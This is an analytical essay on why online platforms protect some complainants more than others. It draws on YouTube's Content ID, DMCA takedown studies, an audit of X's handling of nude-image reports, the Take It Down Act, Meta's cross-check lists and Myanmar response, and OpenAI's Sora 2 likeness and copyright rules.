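Section 512 obliges a host to act on notices, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for copies or pay the owner for them. YouTube does both through Content ID, one of the most expensive voluntary safeguards any platform has built. YouTube introduced it in October 2007, seven months after the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion. A judge ruled in 2010 that section 512 protected YouTube, an appeals court revived part of the case, and the companies settled in 2014. YouTube couldn't have known in 2007 how the case would end. The timing fits pre-emption, although here the opponents had already gone to court.

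According to Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a rightsholder with access to the system gives YouTube a reference copy of a song or film. YouTube turns it into a digital fingerprint, scans uploaded videos for matches and claims any it finds on the owner's behalf. The owner can block the video, track its viewing figures or collect its advertising revenue. In the second half of 2023, the software made 1,008,498,132 claims, while rightsholders made 3,723,117 by hand.

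Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, reported that claims rose 14% in one year, even though fewer rightsholders were eligible to use the system. According to TorrentFreak, only a few thousand approved rightsholders have access. That averages to hundreds of thousands of claims each in 2025.

Everyone else gets a simpler tool.

| Tool | Who may use it | What it does |
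|---|---|---|
| Webform | Anyone | Asks YouTube to remove a video, and to try to stop people uploading it again |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme, and people who have already sent a valid takedown request | Finds copies on other channels, so that the owner can decide what to do about them |
| Content ID | Rightsholders that show they need a large-scale tool, understand copyright and have the resources to run it | Scans uploads, claims matches automatically and can block them or redirect their advertising revenue |

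In the second half of 2023, over 60% of the people and companies that made copyright claims on YouTube used the webform, according to Google. Yet Content ID's few thousand users accounted for over 99% of all copyright actions. By then more than three million channels had the Copyright Match Tool, so smaller creators do get some automatic help. But they don't get a system that acts on copies without their involvement, or a share of the money their copied work earns.

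Restricting access is sensible because a single false fingerprint could claim thousands of innocent videos in a day. Content ID also suits YouTube commercially. TorrentFreak reported that in 2024 rightsholders chose to make money from the video in over 90% of claims, and that Content ID had paid them more than $12 billion since it began. When they choose this, the video stays up and YouTube keeps the audience and can go on selling advertising. YouTube spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its copyright tools, but this ended its conflict with its most dangerous opponents and kept their music on the site. The cost explanation therefore fits Content ID as well as the pressure explanation does.

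YouTube has recently begun to treat people's likenesses somewhat like copyrighted works. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) describes a single menu that now shows video makers both Content ID claims and claims from people who object to an AI imitation of themselves. A likeness claim can block a video, but it can't give the person imitated a share of the video's revenue.

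### Removing too much

Protecting copyright owners burdens people who post lawful material. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) studied this burden in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* by interviewing people on both sides of the process and examining the notices. Their best-known figures come from a sample of about 1,800 requests, drawn from 108 million that copyright owners and their agents sent over six months in 2013. Nearly all were requests to remove links from Google's web search.

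TorrentFreak reported that 28.4% of the requests had features that raised clear questions about their validity, including 4.2% in which the named work did not appear at the address the sender gave. According to The Next Web's *Nearly a third of all DMCA takedown requests are 'questionable', says report* (2016), most of the others were in the wrong format, targeted what might have been fair use (copying that the law allows, for instance in a review), or concerned matters that copyright doesn't cover.

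A badly formatted request may still point to a pirated film, so the study doesn't show that 28% of the removals were mistakes. A post on a University of Akron blog called the study overblown and its data incomplete. The 4.2% of requests that pointed to the wrong material are harder to dismiss. Google granted about 97.5% of requests at the time. Even if every request it refused was one of these, it would still have granted mismatched requests amounting to about 1.7% of the total, or about 1.8 million links in a pool of 108 million.

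Large entertainment rightsholders, or agencies working for them, sent most of the takedown requests to web search, according to Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*. Their software made far more errors than any individual could. In a later version of the study, Urban and colleagues report surprisingly high shares of questionable notices from both software and humans, so small complainants were not more careful. Power therefore explains the number of wrongful removals better than the rate.

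TorrentFreak found that Google processed more than five billion takedown requests in 2025, up from 250,000 a year about 15 years earlier, and that many concerned pages Google's search engine had never listed. In November 2026 the largest sender was Aylo, which owns Pornhub. Most of the addresses it reported weren't in Google's index either, according to Van der Sar. Senders lose almost nothing by making a pointless request, so they have little reason to check.

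On YouTube, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the Content ID claims made in the second half of 2023, but Google reports that over 65% of those disputes succeeded, because the claimant gave up the claim or didn't reply in time. At those rates, claimants gave up or let lapse roughly 2.8 million claims. Nobody knows how many of the undisputed claims were also wrong. People probably dispute the claims they are most confident of defeating, so the success rate for the rest would be lower. But some may not dispute a claim because they don't understand the process or fear a lawsuit. Uploaders are the kind of diffuse group Olson described, since each loses one video and has little reason to organise the others.

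False claimants can exploit the same copyright takedown system without being rich. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes how a false notice briefly suppressed an article about a search-marketing firm. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) reports that Media Nov Records, a year-old company with two shareholders, used an automated tool to claim musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed her video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from the news site 404 Media.

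A firm that small has no lobbyists and no special influence over YouTube. It won because it made the right kind of claim. Shokin recovered her video only when she gained a powerful ally.

### The audit of X

Li and colleagues directly tested how the kind of claim affects takedown. In 2024 they used AI to make five nude pictures, each showing a different invented white woman in her twenties or thirties from the waist up. They used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that none resembled a real person. Then they opened ten nearly identical accounts on X and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts.

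The researchers posed as the women in the pictures. They reported 25 posts, from five of the accounts, on X's form for non-consensual nudity, stating in each report that the photo showed the sender, that she did not consent to the post and that X should remove it immediately. They reported the 25 posts from the other accounts on X's copyright form. In these reports they also demanded immediate removal, but stated that the sender owned the copyright and added the legal declarations that section 512 requires.

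X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours. Removal took about 20 hours on average and about 13 at the fastest. X removed none of the 25 pictures in the nudity group during the three weeks the researchers watched, and it didn't reply to the reports.

X also treated the posting accounts differently. It temporarily suspended all five in the copyright group and emailed each a copy of the complaint. The five in the nudity group received no penalty and no message. Yet X's written policy on non-consensual nudity called for the immediate and permanent suspension of the original poster of such a picture. Someone who had only read X's rules would have expected the nudity reports to have harsher consequences. The codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, were similarly poor evidence of what its members did.

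### How far the result can be trusted

X appeared to handle reports in batches, and removed all the copyright-group pictures of any one woman within minutes of each other. If each batch was a single decision, the audit observed about ten decisions instead of 50. Even then, chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two routes. If the route made no difference and X was going to act on five of the ten batches, the probability that these would be exactly the five copyright batches is one in 252.

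The two sets of reports differed in more than their legal basis. The copyright message was much longer, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a shorter version. The copyright reports were also sent a week after the others, so a change at X in between could have affected the result. Finally, X's nudity form required official identification, which an invented woman doesn't have. If X rejected the reports for that reason, a real victim with a passport might have done better, although X never told the researchers that anything was missing, as it had with their trial copyright notice.

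The number of people who had seen the pictures did not determine the order in which X dealt with them. The posts averaged about eight views each over three weeks, so a company that dealt with the most damaging posts first might reasonably have left them all until last. But X dealt with the pictures in the copyright group in a day, though their audience was just as small.

A better alternative explanation is that nudity reports are harder to judge. X allows consensual pornography, and its staff can't tell from a picture whether the person in it agreed to the post. They don't face the equivalent problem with copyright, because under Section 512 a host that receives a proper notice can remove the file without finding out who owns it. X could have taken the sender's word on nudity reports too. It would then have removed some consensual pictures by mistake, as it presumably removes some lawful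 copies now.

The audit covered only X, for about four weeks soon after a new owner had loosened its moderation, so it can't show how Meta or TikTok would have acted. It also left out famous victims. In January 2024, fake nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift drew tens of millions of views on X. The company removed them and temporarily blocked searches for her name without needing a copyright notice, apparently because of the publicity.

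### Legal backing without wealth

The audit's strength is that it holds the complainant constant. The same five women complained by both routes, and none of them had money, a lawyer, followers or an organisation. Their complaints failed under X's own rules but succeeded under a federal statute. Li said in an interview for *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) that "X responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies."

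The legal claim in those notices was very weak. In the United States, a picture made entirely by AI generally has no copyright. Nobody had registered the pictures, so nobody could have claimed statutory damages, and the supposed owners didn't exist. X would have risked nothing by ignoring all 25 notices. It evidently applied one procedure to any notice that met the legal requirements, without assessing the threat case by case. This is cheaper than paying lawyers to separate serious claimants from harmless ones, and it lets people with no power of their own benefit from a procedure that companies adopted because they feared film studios and record labels.

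Of the five explanations, law therefore fits the audit best. Pressure in the narrow sense of the complainant's own resources can't explain the difference, but pressure from lobbying may explain the law. The entertainment industry lobbied hard over the DMCA, and internet companies secured the safe harbour in return for accepting takedown. In the 1990s there was no comparable lobby for people in intimate pictures, who were fewer then and had strong reasons to stay anonymous. Once an organised group wins a statute, the law can protect it for decades without the group having to threaten each company again.

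Copyright takedown is of limited use to victims whose intimate images are shared without consent. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman can send a notice about a picture she took herself but not about one that a former boyfriend took or that someone filmed in secret. With an AI-made image, she may own only the ordinary photograph it was made from. When she sends a copyright notice, X also discloses her name and address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the person she fears. According to Li and colleagues, one in eight American adults has had intimate material shared without consent or been threatened with it. If platforms prioritized complaints by the size of the harm, one would expect them to answer these among the first.

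### The Take It Down Act

In May 2025, President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. The law gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement, and platforms face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

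The new duty resembles section 512, but the victim has less control over its enforcement. A copyright owner can sue a platform, whereas the Act gives the person in the picture no right to sue a platform that ignores her. She has to report it to the FTC and hope that officials act. In Mitchell, Agle and Wood's terms, she has a legitimate and urgent claim but depends on an ally for power. Victims also needed an ally to get the law passed, and First Lady Melania Trump championed the bill, much as Wilson's theory of entrepreneurial politics would predict for a large group without a lobby.

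Platforms responded to the deadline. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of 16 apps and websites between 12 and 19 May. By the last day, the reviewers had found some way to report AI-made intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. X had added an option that named the Act. Roblox, a gaming platform, said its tool would open on the day of the deadline, while Meta said it had complied for several months. The law explanation predicts this pattern, in which protections appear around the date a statute takes effect.

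However, a reporting form is weak evidence of protection, since X already had one in 2024. Indicator checked whether the forms existed but not whether the images came down. Repeating the audit of X under the new law would be a much better test. It would also show whether a duty that only the FTC can enforce works as well as one that copyright owners enforce themselves.

The FTC began the week before the deadline, when its chairman wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of their obligations (FTC, 2026). On the day of the deadline, it opened a website for complaints. It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. FTC staff had apparently found no process on those sites for victims to request removal. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) reports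 that federal prosecutors in New York also announced the arrest of two people under the Act. In September the FTC was still asking victims to report platforms (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

Removal requests may not work on some sites. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that appears to honour neither copyright notices nor requests under the new Act, and offers no formal way to ask for removal. Such a law works only if companies fear penalties, so it does little against operators the authorities can't find or have no jurisdiction over. Victims must also keep searching for new copies themselves, because the duty to remove an image starts only when someone reports it.

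The Take It Down Act may also lead platforms to remove too much. Someone who loses a post to a false copyright notice can send a counter-notice and expect the platform to restore it. The Act has no equivalent, and it gives platforms immunity when they wrongly remove a picture in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and this immunity would lead platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". She worries most about sex workers whose pictures are consensual, about trans people and about political speech. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* also warns of abusive requests. So far these warnings rest mainly on the record of copyright takedown. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urges companies to publish figures on requests under the Act, which would let outsiders check whether the warnings are right.

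Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be politically uneven. Platforms close to the Trump administration, X in particular, might escape penalties whether or not they comply, while companies with weaker political ties might remove whatever anyone reports. Trump told Congress, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". If enforcement follows political favour, a woman's chance of getting a picture removed will depend on which platform it appears on, even though the law gives her the same right on all of them.

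## Which users and countries Facebook's moderation protected

X's response to nude images depended on which form the victim filled in, and Facebook's could also depend on who had posted them. The Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person on Facebook and Instagram without their consent. The images stayed up for more than a day and drew 56 million views. The company normally disabled accounts for this, but it only removed Neymar's content, and it later signed a deal with him to stream games on Facebook.

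The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes the case. The Board reviews content decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and funds the Board. Facebook is a useful test because one company applies one set of published rules to billions of people. If it treats some users or countries better than others, neither the written rules nor its founder's beliefs can easily explain the difference.

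### Cross-check

According to Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), the company built cross-check to avoid removing posts by mistake. Mistakes were common. When the Board began its review, Meta was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant about a million errors daily.

If an ordinary user's post appeared to break the rules, Meta usually removed it or covered it with a warning. If the user was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team also thought it broke the rules, a second team looked at it and could excuse it, for example as newsworthy. Hard cases went on to legal, policy and communications staff, and sometimes to senior executives. A post could go through as many as five reviews, and stayed up for good once any reviewer cleared it.

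This procedure favours listed users even if every reviewer is impartial. Suppose each reviewer wrongly clears a tenth of the posts that break the rules. If two further reviewers must agree before Meta removes a post, 19% of such posts stay up, and if four must agree, 34% do.

Reviews were also slow. They took more than five days on average, but about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. One post waited 222 days. Most people see a post while it is new, so a late removal did little for anyone the post had harmed.

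Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Says Its Rules Apply to All*, revealed the extent of the cross-check programme in the Wall Street Journal, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. The Journal reported that cross-check covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly has a 'secret elite' of users*. That was fewer than one in 500 of Facebook's users. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a 2019 internal review that had already called the favouritism "not publicly defensible".

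Meta chose which accounts to protect partly by how much money they spent or brought in, and partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with the complaint if Meta made a mistake. Accounts whose complaints might reach the chief executive got the highest rating. The Oversight Board concluded that a key purpose was to avoid provoking people who could reach top executives or create a public controversy. This is unusually direct evidence for the pressure explanation. Researchers normally have to estimate a group's power from its budget or membership, but Meta itself estimated how much trouble each account could cause and protected accounts accordingly.

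Meta also had a team to make sure every eligible government official was on the lists. It had no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders, though it cited journalists in conflict zones when defending the programme.

Concern about harm could explain some of the extra care in cross-check too, since wrongly deleting a president's post deprives millions of people of it. But a large audience also makes a dangerous post more dangerous. A company trying to minimise harm would have hidden the worst posts while it reviewed them, as the Board recommended. Meta told the Board that it generally prioritised avoiding mistaken removals because of "the perception of censorship".

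Listed users didn't always need the help. Over one year, the share of their flagged posts that reviewers cleared varied between 30% and 90%. In 2021 Meta began offering a similar review for posts by anyone, and reviewers cleared 70–80% of these. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because software had selected these posts partly because flagging them looked like a mistake. Meta still guaranteed a review only to listed accounts. Other users got one if staff had time, and otherwise Meta removed the post.

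When a government asked Meta to take down a post, specialised staff could act at once, even against a listed account.

The Board never saw the names on the lists. After almost five months, Meta gave it only limited data on each account, such as country and language, so nobody outside the company can tell how many dissidents the lists protected alongside the celebrities.

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. In its response, Meta accepted two of the first eleven in full and seven in part, and rejected two. It agreed to keep accounts listed for human rights reasons apart from those listed for business reasons where possible. It refused to let users apply for protection, arguing that bad actors would exploit the process. Its legal and partnerships teams continued to decide who qualified for three of the six lists. The Board later reported that Meta had promised more protection for journalists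 and human rights defenders. Meta's staff had identified the favouritism in 2019, but most of these changes came after the leak.

### Effort by country

The lists also favoured the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the accounts on the lists and 42% of the posts reviewed through them. Facebook's revenue per person there was about three times as high as in Europe and 12 times as high as in Asia-Pacific.

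Facebook's work on misinformation was even more lopsided. TIME reported that Facebook devoted 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States, though North Americans were only 10% of its daily users. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported 84%, citing a 2020 summary. The Wall Street Journal's figures, as relayed by Business Insider, were 2.8 million of 3.2 million hours, or 87.5%. Even if all the North American users had lived in the United States, these figures would mean Facebook spent between 47 and 63 times as much time per user there as elsewhere.

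That gap is several times larger than the gap in revenue, so advertising income can't fully explain it. Legal risk explains even less, because Section 230 protects Facebook from most American lawsuits over false posts. American politicians, journalists and advertisers, however, could all put pressure on the company. But the United States also had a presidential election and a pandemic in 2020, which may have made false posts there unusually dangerous. The figures also leave out hate speech and incitement, so they don't measure moderation as a whole.

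Facebook had a separate ranking for elections. At the end of 2019, it sorted the world's countries into four tiers, according to Platformer's *The tier list*.

| Tier | Countries | Protection around elections |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Brazil, India, United States | "War rooms" for continuous monitoring, dashboards, and warnings to local election officials |
| One | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar, with less enforcement and fewer alerts outside the election period |
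| Two | 22 others | No war rooms |
| Three | All the rest | Staff stepped in only if moderators passed a post up to them |

India's place in the top tier depended on more than money. India had 340 million Facebook users, more than any other country, so a dangerous rumour could hurt many people there. It also had a government that the company didn't want to offend.

Being in the top tier didn't protect everyone in India. Facebook researchers studied accounts spreading inflammatory posts that were linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), a Hindu nationalist organisation with ties to the government. One user had drawn over 30 million views. Facebook had no classifiers (software that flags suspect posts) for Hindi or Bengali, so much of the material went undetected. Staff had not proposed restricting the RSS itself "given political sensitivities". Texas Public Radio (2020) reported a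 similar allegation, that a Facebook executive in India told staff to leave a politician's profile up to avoid harming relations with the government. Facebook denied this and said no single employee could make such a decision. It eventually banned the politician after a public outcry.

Other countries had even less protection. In 2020 Facebook rated Myanmar, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the countries at highest risk, but it had no misinformation classifiers for any of them. It also had no hate speech classifiers for Ethiopia, which was in a civil war. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* describes a January 2021 note, written months before the Taliban took over Afghanistan, which found that Facebook had translated only a few of its hate speech reporting categories into Pashto.

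Facebook's director of human rights policy, Miranda Sissons, told Platformer that the company set priorities as the United Nations recommends, by the scale and severity of a harm and whether the company could remedy it. She said native speakers moderated posts in more than 70 languages, while the UN has only six official ones. According to an internal note, classifiers usually took a year to build once a country became a priority, and should be built first where violence was continuing. Staff had also responded to clashes in Bangladesh and protests in Pakistan, neither of which was a rich advertising market.

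This is a good defence of the ranking and shows that expected harm influenced where Facebook directed its staff, but it is a weaker defence of the gaps. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, so the language can't have been too small to justify the cost. In Ethiopia, Facebook had recognised the danger but hadn't paid for the tools to deal with it.

### Myanmar

The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, had almost no power. Most were stateless, they needed permission to travel between villages, and the government took away their right to vote before the 2015 election. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began burning Rohingya villages and killing the inhabitants. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission on Myanmar* (2018) called an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Nearly 725,000 people fled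 to Bangladesh within a year.

The investigators held the army chiefly responsible and traced the killings to decades of persecution. But they also called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, it was the internet, and judged its response "slow and ineffective" (Euronews, 2018). At the height of the operations, the army's commander-in-chief used Facebook to describe the Rohingya as a problem that earlier governments had left unfinished. Nobody has established how much of the violence Facebook caused, and the investigators called for an independent inquiry into this.

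Facebook commissioned and paid for the *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) by Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, but BSR kept editorial control. In the company's summary, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) accepted the study's conclusion that before 2018 Facebook hadn't done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. Opinio Juris objected in *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) that news reports presented this as a confession, while the study itself was much blander.

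By November 2018 Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages. It found 63% of the hate speech it acted on there before any user reported it, up from 13% a year earlier, though that percentage doesn't show how much hate speech Facebook missed. Warofka also notes that many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a non-standard encoding of Burmese letters, which made automatic detection harder. But Facebook could still hire people who read Burmese, as it eventually did.

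The timing suggests that outside pressure played a large part in that decision. Christopher Sidoti, one of the UN investigators, said in Gizmodo that Facebook was "largely passive" at the height of the violence in 2017. CyberScoop reported that a year later, on the day the UN mission released its findings, Facebook banned the commander-in-chief along with dozens of other pages and accounts, which together had almost 12 million followers. His part in the killings had been publicly known during that year.

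By mid-2018, before the final report, the share of hate speech that Facebook found on its own had already reached 52%. But the mission had delivered an interim report to the Human Rights Council by then, so this improvement may also owe something to the UN. The Rohingya got more protection once they had an ally that Facebook couldn't ignore, but too late for thousands of them.

### The changes of January 2025

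On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States. It replaced them with Community Notes, in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. Meta made this and other major changes to its moderation without consulting its Oversight Board, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant'*.

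Meta decided to replace professional fact-checkers with volunteers when power in Washington was about to change hands. The harm from false posts had presumably stayed much the same, so the timing suggests that Meta was responding to political pressure rather than to the size of the harm. But Meta could have made the same decision for other reasons, since volunteers cost less and it had told the Oversight Board years earlier that it worried about seeming to censor people. The change of government may therefore explain the timing of the decision better than the motive.

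Meta at first kept its fact-checkers outside the United States. Political pressure could explain this, because the political change was American, but so could concern about harm, because a company worried about harm would have avoided making its first cuts in countries at war.

In late 2025 Meta asked its Oversight Board how to extend Community Notes abroad. The Board warned of real-world harm in conflict zones, repressive states and countries approaching elections, according to Tech Policy Press' *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (2026). The Board advised Meta to withhold the feature from countries with conflict or deep polarisation, and doubted that notes could be the main defence against misinformation anywhere.

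A Community Note is a collective good in Olson's sense. Everyone who reads the post benefits, but the volunteer who writes the note gives up time and may be at risk under a repressive government. *Meta Oversight Board weighs cautious rollout of Community Notes*, a summary of the Board's opinion, reports that the system works best in places with many active contributors and a strong civil society. If Meta relied on Community Notes everywhere, people in countries like Myanmar would have to organise much of their own protection.

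## Film characters, actors and ordinary people in OpenAI's Sora 2

Facebook applied one set of published rules unequally, whereas OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, released on 30 September 2025, had different rules for different groups from the start. Users typed a description and got a ten-second video with sound, which they could share in an app that resembled TikTok. Many wanted videos of celebrities or cartoon characters, which Sora allowed or blocked depending on whether the subject was alive, dead or fictional.

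### The rules at launch

| Who appears in the video | Rule at launch | Rule by mid-November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted characters | Allowed unless the owner opted out | Well-known characters blocked unless the owner agrees |
| Living people | Blocked unless they consent through the app | The same, with stronger filters |
| Dead public figures | Allowed | Allowed unless their representatives object |

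Living people had the strictest rule. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the software blocked videos of real people unless they had consented through a feature called cameo. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explained that users consented by uploading a short video of their own face and choosing whether only they, their friends or everyone could use it. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) adds that these users could see every video containing their likeness, including other people's drafts, and could delete any of those videos or withdraw permission.

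OpenAI also restricted uploads of images that showed a realistic person. This mattered most to people who weren't famous. A video generator may be able to depict a film star without an uploaded picture, but someone who wants a fake video of a neighbour usually has to supply one.

Film studios got less protection. OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about the opt-out process only in the week or so before the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* that OpenAI wouldn't accept a single request covering everything a studio owned. Disney opted out anyway, and users found they couldn't generate Darth Vader, though they could still generate SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario.

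OpenAI said that Sora blocked attempts to imitate living musicians or existing music. Copyright protects cartoon characters as well as songs, so the law can't easily explain why OpenAI blocked the songs but allowed the characters. A commercial reason is more likely, since playing with favourite characters was one of the app's most popular uses.

The *System Card* had no separate rule for the dead, and users made many videos of them. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* describes videos of Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech and Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets. OpenAI defended such videos by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

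### Three weeks of changes

OpenAI made concessions on characters first. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change on 3 October, three days after the launch. In *Sora update #1*, Altman promised owners control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the right to forbid any use. He also planned to share revenue with owners who allowed their characters to appear. *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* reported that, when later asked why OpenAI had changed its policy, Altman said the company had spoken with stakeholders and that people had reacted differently once they saw real videos.

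The Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade association, made its public statement only on 6 October. In *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025), its chairman said that OpenAI, not copyright owners, was responsible for preventing infringement, and called for "immediate and decisive action". The pressure also included weeks of lobbying and legal threats, some of it behind the scenes, according to Ma's *OpenAI backtracks after copyright battle with Bryan Cranston and Hollywood studios*.

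Talent agencies opted their clients out in bulk, so the actors they represented didn't need to know about Sora themselves. WME notified OpenAI that it was opting out all of its clients, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*. Two other large agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency (UTA), also opted their clients out, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*.

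Families of the dead had to complain for themselves. Zelda Williams, whose father, the comedian Robin Williams, died in 2014, begged people to stop sending her videos of him. On 7 October Bernice King made the same plea about her father, Martin Luther King Jr., who died in 1968, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*. By the next day OpenAI was saying that representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask it to block depictions of them, but it didn't say what counted as recent.

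On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would stop making videos of him while the company improved its protections for historical figures. Their joint statement said that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likeness, and it dropped the word "recently". Bernice King, a lawyer, runs the King Center, a nonprofit her mother founded in 1968. Like the organisations of Olson's doctors and trade unionists, the center already existed when the new threat appeared.

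The best-known complaint came from Bryan Cranston, who played Walter White in the television series *Breaking Bad*. His agency, UTA, noticed a video of White with Michael Jackson and alerted Cranston and Sony, which produced the series. Cranston went to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October SAG-AFTRA (2025) published a joint statement with Cranston, OpenAI, UTA, Creative Artists Agency and the agents' trade association. OpenAI expressed regret for the videos, said it had strengthened its filters and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

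The joint statement says OpenAI had required consent from the start, and the *System Card* supports this, although some news reports presented the consent rule as a concession to Hollywood. Cranston won better enforcement of the existing rule. The statement extends the right to refuse to "all artists, performers, and individuals", but filters that recognise a name or a famous face would do little for people who are not famous.

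Complaints followed from a Japanese trade association that represents the animators Studio Ghibli and several video game makers. OpenAI was responding to them in early November, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2025), in *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market*, and had already set up filters to block well-known characters unless their owners agreed.

### People without agents or estates

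Before the launch, OpenAI tested Sora for several kinds of harm to ordinary people, using thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden videos. Its filters blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used a real person's likeness, 96.0% of other sexual videos and 95.1% of violent ones. None of the six categories in the published results concerns copyrighted characters, so OpenAI's safety testing at that stage was not organised around the studios' interests.

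The filters still let through almost one in 20 of the violent test videos. 404 Media's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Floods Social Media With Videos of Women Being Strangled* describes accounts on X and TikTok that, from mid-October, posted AI videos of women and girls being strangled. One account posted dozens, most showing a "teenage girl". These videos broke OpenAI's rules, but if the girl was invented, there was no victim to demand their removal.

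Other videos used real women. *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter the consumer group Public Citizen sent to Altman on 10 November, cites a Business Insider report on fetish videos of women who had made their cameos available for other people's videos. The videos showed them pregnant, inflated like balloons or as giants, which they hadn't agreed to. None of this involved nudity, and CyberScoop notes that the letter doesn't accuse users of making pornography with Sora.

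A woman in this position could delete the video in the app. If someone had already copied it to another platform, she had to find it there herself, whereas Cranston had an agency to detect and challenge misuse of his likeness. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies face allegations of prioritising profits over effective rightsholder-oriented guardrails* quotes Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS, who argued that ordinary people have no practical way to detect or challenge such misuse across the internet.

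The consent check could also fail. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, told TIME that it had got past Sora's protections against impersonation within 24 hours for every person it tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system to do so. Reality Defender used public footage of chief executives and entertainers, so its test is weaker evidence about people who rarely appear on video, though a former partner might have plenty of footage of someone who isn't famous.

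Reporters noticed early on that OpenAI was improving its protections unevenly. On 10 October, NPR's *Sora gives deepfakes 'a publicist and a distribution deal'* (2025) found that celebrity videos had become harder to make, while Sora would still show someone being arrested or wearing a Nazi uniform. When the campaign group Ekō set up teen accounts, the app recommended antisemitic caricatures and racist videos within minutes, and no estate can file a request on behalf of everyone such stereotypes insult.

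J.B. Branch, who wrote Public Citizen's letter, told Ortutay and O'Brien that OpenAI was willing to respond to "the outrage of a very small population". The timing supports him, but King's estate only wanted OpenAI to block depictions of one man, which is easy, while Public Citizen wanted it to withdraw the whole product. Even a narrower demand to stop the fetish videos would have required software to detect which harmless-looking scenes were humiliating.

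By 23 March 2026, ordinary users could turn on a stricter setting that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). This would have helped the women in the fetish videos, provided they knew about it. OpenAI's safety posts give no figures on how quickly staff dealt with users' reports, so a direct comparison with Cranston's three weeks isn't possible.

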